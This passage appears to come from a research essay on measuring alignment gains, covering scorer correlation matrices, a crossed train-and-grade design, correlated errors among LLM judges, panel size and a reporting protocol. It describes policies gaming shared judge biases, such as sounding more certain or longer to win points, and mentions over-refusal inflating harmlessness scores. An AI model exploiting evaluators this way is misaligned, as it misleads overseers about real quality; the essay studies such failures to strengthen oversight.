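Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on measures of over-refusal, which penalise turning down harmless requests. A matrix for harmlessness should therefore include both traits. Otherwise, every scorer could give a higher score to a policy that refuses nearly everything.

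*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, has a more complete design, with five protocols for each of nine symptoms. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske wanted. But the figures were 0.84 and 0.51 for Chinese conversations, compared with 0.55 and 0.05 for English ones. Pooling the languages hid how much harder the symptoms were to tell apart in Chinese. A developer could miss a similar difference by pooling medical questions with small talk.

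Another matrix shows how a poor result can look acceptable. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two text-analysis methods to infer psychological traits from online posts. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. Within each post, however, the two trait profiles correlated at 0.71, which the paper treats as sufficient for modelling personas. That figure could be high because some traits score higher than others in almost every post, so it is weak evidence that the methods can distinguish one post from another. The same would apply to judges that rate all of a policy's answers high on helpfulness and low on humour.

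Convergence also depends on the trait. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts and agreed well only on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, human and LLM judges' ratings correlated at 0.63 for how guarded a model was but at 0.25 for how deferential it was.

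That study compared only 25 models, a small sample for estimating a matrix of correlations. A correlation of 0.5 across 25 models has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. Across 500 separate answers, the interval is 0.43 to 0.56, so a developer can learn more about the scorers from many answers by one policy than from a leaderboard of a few dozen models.

### Training one policy per scorer

A matrix can reveal that scorers share a bias, but not how much of a training gain is due to it, since correlations ignore averages. Crossing the scorers with the policies they train gives a direct estimate:

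1. Choose two unrelated scorers, A and B. Fix the training prompts, the algorithm and the number of steps in advance.
2. Starting from the same model, train one policy on A's scores and another on B's.
3. Have both policies and the starting model answer a new set of prompts.
4. Have both scorers grade all the answers without telling them which model wrote which.
5. For each scorer, subtract the starting model's average score from each policy's average.

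Suppose the gains are as follows.

| | Gain according to A | Gain according to B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on A | 20 | 12 |
| Policy trained on B | 11 | 18 |

On the diagonal, each policy is graded by its own training scorer. In the other two cells, each scorer acts as the independent evaluator of a policy it did not train. Dividing the off-diagonal total by the diagonal total gives 23 / 38, a retained share of 0.61. A slightly better estimate is

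$$\sqrt{\frac{12 \times 11}{20 \times 18}} = 0.61$$

The two estimates agree here, but only the square-root formula works when the scorers use their scales differently. Suppose B's scores cover half as wide a range, so its gains are 6 and 9. The policy trained on A then appears to keep 6 / 20, or 30%, of its gain, and the policy trained on B 11 / 9, or 122%. The square-root formula still gives 0.61, because B's scale appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. A difference in quality between the policies cancels in the same way, since it multiplies a whole row. The subtraction in step 5 has already removed any constant strictness.

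If each gain has an independent standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for the share is about 0.53 to 0.70. This interval accounts for variation from the choice of prompts, but not for differences between training runs. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show how large those differences are.

The design can't detect errors that A and B share. Suppose 4 points of every gain come from longer answers, which both scorers overrate. The off-diagonal gains should then be 8 and 7, and the true retained share is 0.39, but the table gives 0.61. A column of human ratings would help. However, no policy here was trained on human ratings, so the scale of those ratings does not cancel, and the developer has to put the human-rated gains in comparable units first.

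Genuine disagreement between the scorers about what counts as a good answer can distort the estimate in the other direction. Giving both the same short definition of quality reduces this problem, but a shared detailed rubric would also make their methods more alike.

A developer can add a second trait by rewarding only harmlessness but having both scorers also rate accuracy. If A's accuracy ratings rise for the policy trained on A's scores and B's ratings of that policy do not, A's general impression of the policy is the likely cause. Accuracy then works somewhat like a marker variable, although training may really have changed it.

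Li and colleagues used a similar design to measure preference leakage, and it has the same limitation that two judges with the same preferences look unbiased.

### Correlated errors among AI judges

Judges from different companies would make good independent evaluators if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

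After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, adding about 5 points for each standard deviation in either model's accuracy. Choosing a strong judge from another company therefore removes less of the overlap in errors than one might expect.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as mistakes. The retained share could therefore be too low for a policy that has become better than its evaluator.

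Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement to expect from two independent models with the same accuracies. Independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1.

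In one study, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult academic questions, without seeing the correct answers. The marks a model received correlated with its similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Much of this reflects accuracy, because weak models resemble a capable judge less. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were still substantial, between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

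Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies used models that are now old, but newer evidence supports their findings.

#### How many judges a panel is worth

A common response to bias is to use a panel of judges. If the errors of $n$ judges each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors correlate at $\rho$, their average score has an error variance of $\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$. The number of independent judges that would do equally well is

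$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\rho}$$

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent judges, since 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5. Twenty such judges are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise the figure above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

Two studies applied this formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers in datasets with known preferences.

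| Panel | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general preferences (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three, safety preferences (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.4 |
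| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet their errors were more correlated than those of three models from Google. Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent, but not always more accurate. On general preferences, the three leading models' majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On safety preferences, the mixed panel was right more often (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

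In Kohli's experiment, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

Faulty labels could explain some of this. Suppose 4% of a dataset's labels are wrong, good judges disagree with all of those labels, and each judge also makes independent mistakes on 4% of the other items. Every judge would then appear 92% accurate, and their errors would correlate at 0.49. The three leading models had a similar correlation on general preferences, where their average accuracy was also 92%. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their small open models, but those models made many more real mistakes,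 so wrong labels would matter less for them.

In Kohli's data, the reference was the majority view of people who often disagreed, so some of the panel's shared errors may have been defensible readings. Adjusting for how much people disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset, though this adjustment would not correct for cases where all the judges preferred a minority reading. The true correlations are probably lower than those in the table, but how much lower is hard to say.

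Repeating the same judge adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of several copies of a Qwen3 judge correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Using five copies of the smallest model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent either.

Adding judges to a panel reduces random error but not a bias that all the judges share. A larger panel would therefore give about the same inflated retained share as a single judge, with a narrower margin of error.

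### Judges that miss changes of substance

Much research on judges tests whether irrelevant changes affect their verdicts, and by that standard they have improved. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found almost no bias toward longer answers. But raw agreement with the reference labels overstated the judges' skill by 33 to 41 percentage points compared with a measure that adjusts for chance. Some judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on one may be a poor choice for a different task.

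The August 2026 study *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested whether relevant changes affect the verdict as they should. Seven judges graded whether scientific claims went further than the evidence behind them. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order, while others widened the claim, for example from some cases to all cases, or made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people checked the edits, and the researchers kept those where a majority agreed on whether the edit made the claim stronger.

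The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off for a changed verdict so that its verdicts would stay the same after at least 90% of the surface edits. At those cut-offs, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the surface edits on average, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits to the substance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56% of the edits to the substance, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%. Verdicts changed about 45% of the time when a quantifier was made stronger and only 21% of the time when a hedge was deleted.

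Stability alone is no evidence that a judge is valid, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would be perfectly stable. Agreement between judges has the same weakness. If several judges all miss the deletion of "may" from an answer, they will all score it as highly as before, and a policy trained on any of them can learn to sound more certain without losing points on the others. The false gain would then appear in every cell of the crossed design.

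The study covers only one quality, and the judges were mostly small, cheap models. A looser cut-off would have caught more changes but also produced more reactions to surface edits. The 94.5% figure does not cover padding, because the annotators could not agree on whether longer versions made the same claim, and the researchers had to exclude those versions.

A developer can run a small version of this test on any evaluator by introducing an error into each of 100 of the policy's answers, having people confirm that each edited version is worse, and checking how often the evaluator's score falls. If the evaluator misses most of the errors, its scores can't show whether accuracy has improved.

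### A reporting protocol and its costs

These results suggest four practices for developers who report an alignment gain.

One evaluator should stay out of every decision. It should not supply training data or rewards, choose among checkpoints or prompts, or decide when to stop.

Evaluating with a different LLM judge is not enough, because leading models share errors across companies. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that text written to score well with one judge also scored well with others. Human raters are a better check, as are tests with known answers where they fit the trait. Some researchers already do part of this. For example, *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) checks its main judge against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and human ratings of harmlessness and honesty.

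A report should name the exact version of each judge or reward model, the models whose text or labels it learned from, and any rubric it shares with another scorer. It should do the same for the models that wrote the training answers.

Studies should report the gain separately for each scorer, because an average hides disagreement between scorers. Readers also need the scores before and after training, the number of answers, the margin of error and the retained share.

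The same version of a judge should grade both models' answers in the same session. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judge versions and found that the versions in every pair differed in strictness, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who graded the old model in spring and the new one in autumn could mistake such a shift for an improvement in the model. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

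Regrading saved answers is the cheapest part of the protocol. With three models, 1,000 prompts and two judges, it takes only 6,000 verdicts. Human ratings cost more, but often less than developers might expect. In the study of 25 models, 151 people gave 906 ratings at $2.50 per session, for a total of about $380 before fees.

The crossed design takes more computing because it doubles the training. A developer could try it on a smaller model first, but a smaller policy may exploit its scorer less, or in different ways. Building a matrix over many public models is a larger project. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 processors, though they released their data so that others can add a new benchmark with much less computing. Disclosing lineage takes almost no computing, but companies may regard the details as trade secrets.

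The closest published proposal is *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM as a judge. Five cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. Users report the judge's model family, version, date of access, prompt and cost, and provide evidence that its scores are valid. The cards also cover matters that the protocol above leaves out, such as whose values the criteria reflect and what harm a wrong result could do.

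One of the 45 questions covers whether the judge is used for data, training, evaluation or something else, but none covers whether the judge, or a related model, also trained the model it is now grading. A developer could therefore answer every question truthfully about a judge like the one used for Zephyr, and a reader might still not learn that the same model had supplied the training preferences. Adding a question about that overlap and a table of gains by scorer would fit most of the protocol into the reporting form that Chehbouni and colleagues have already designed.
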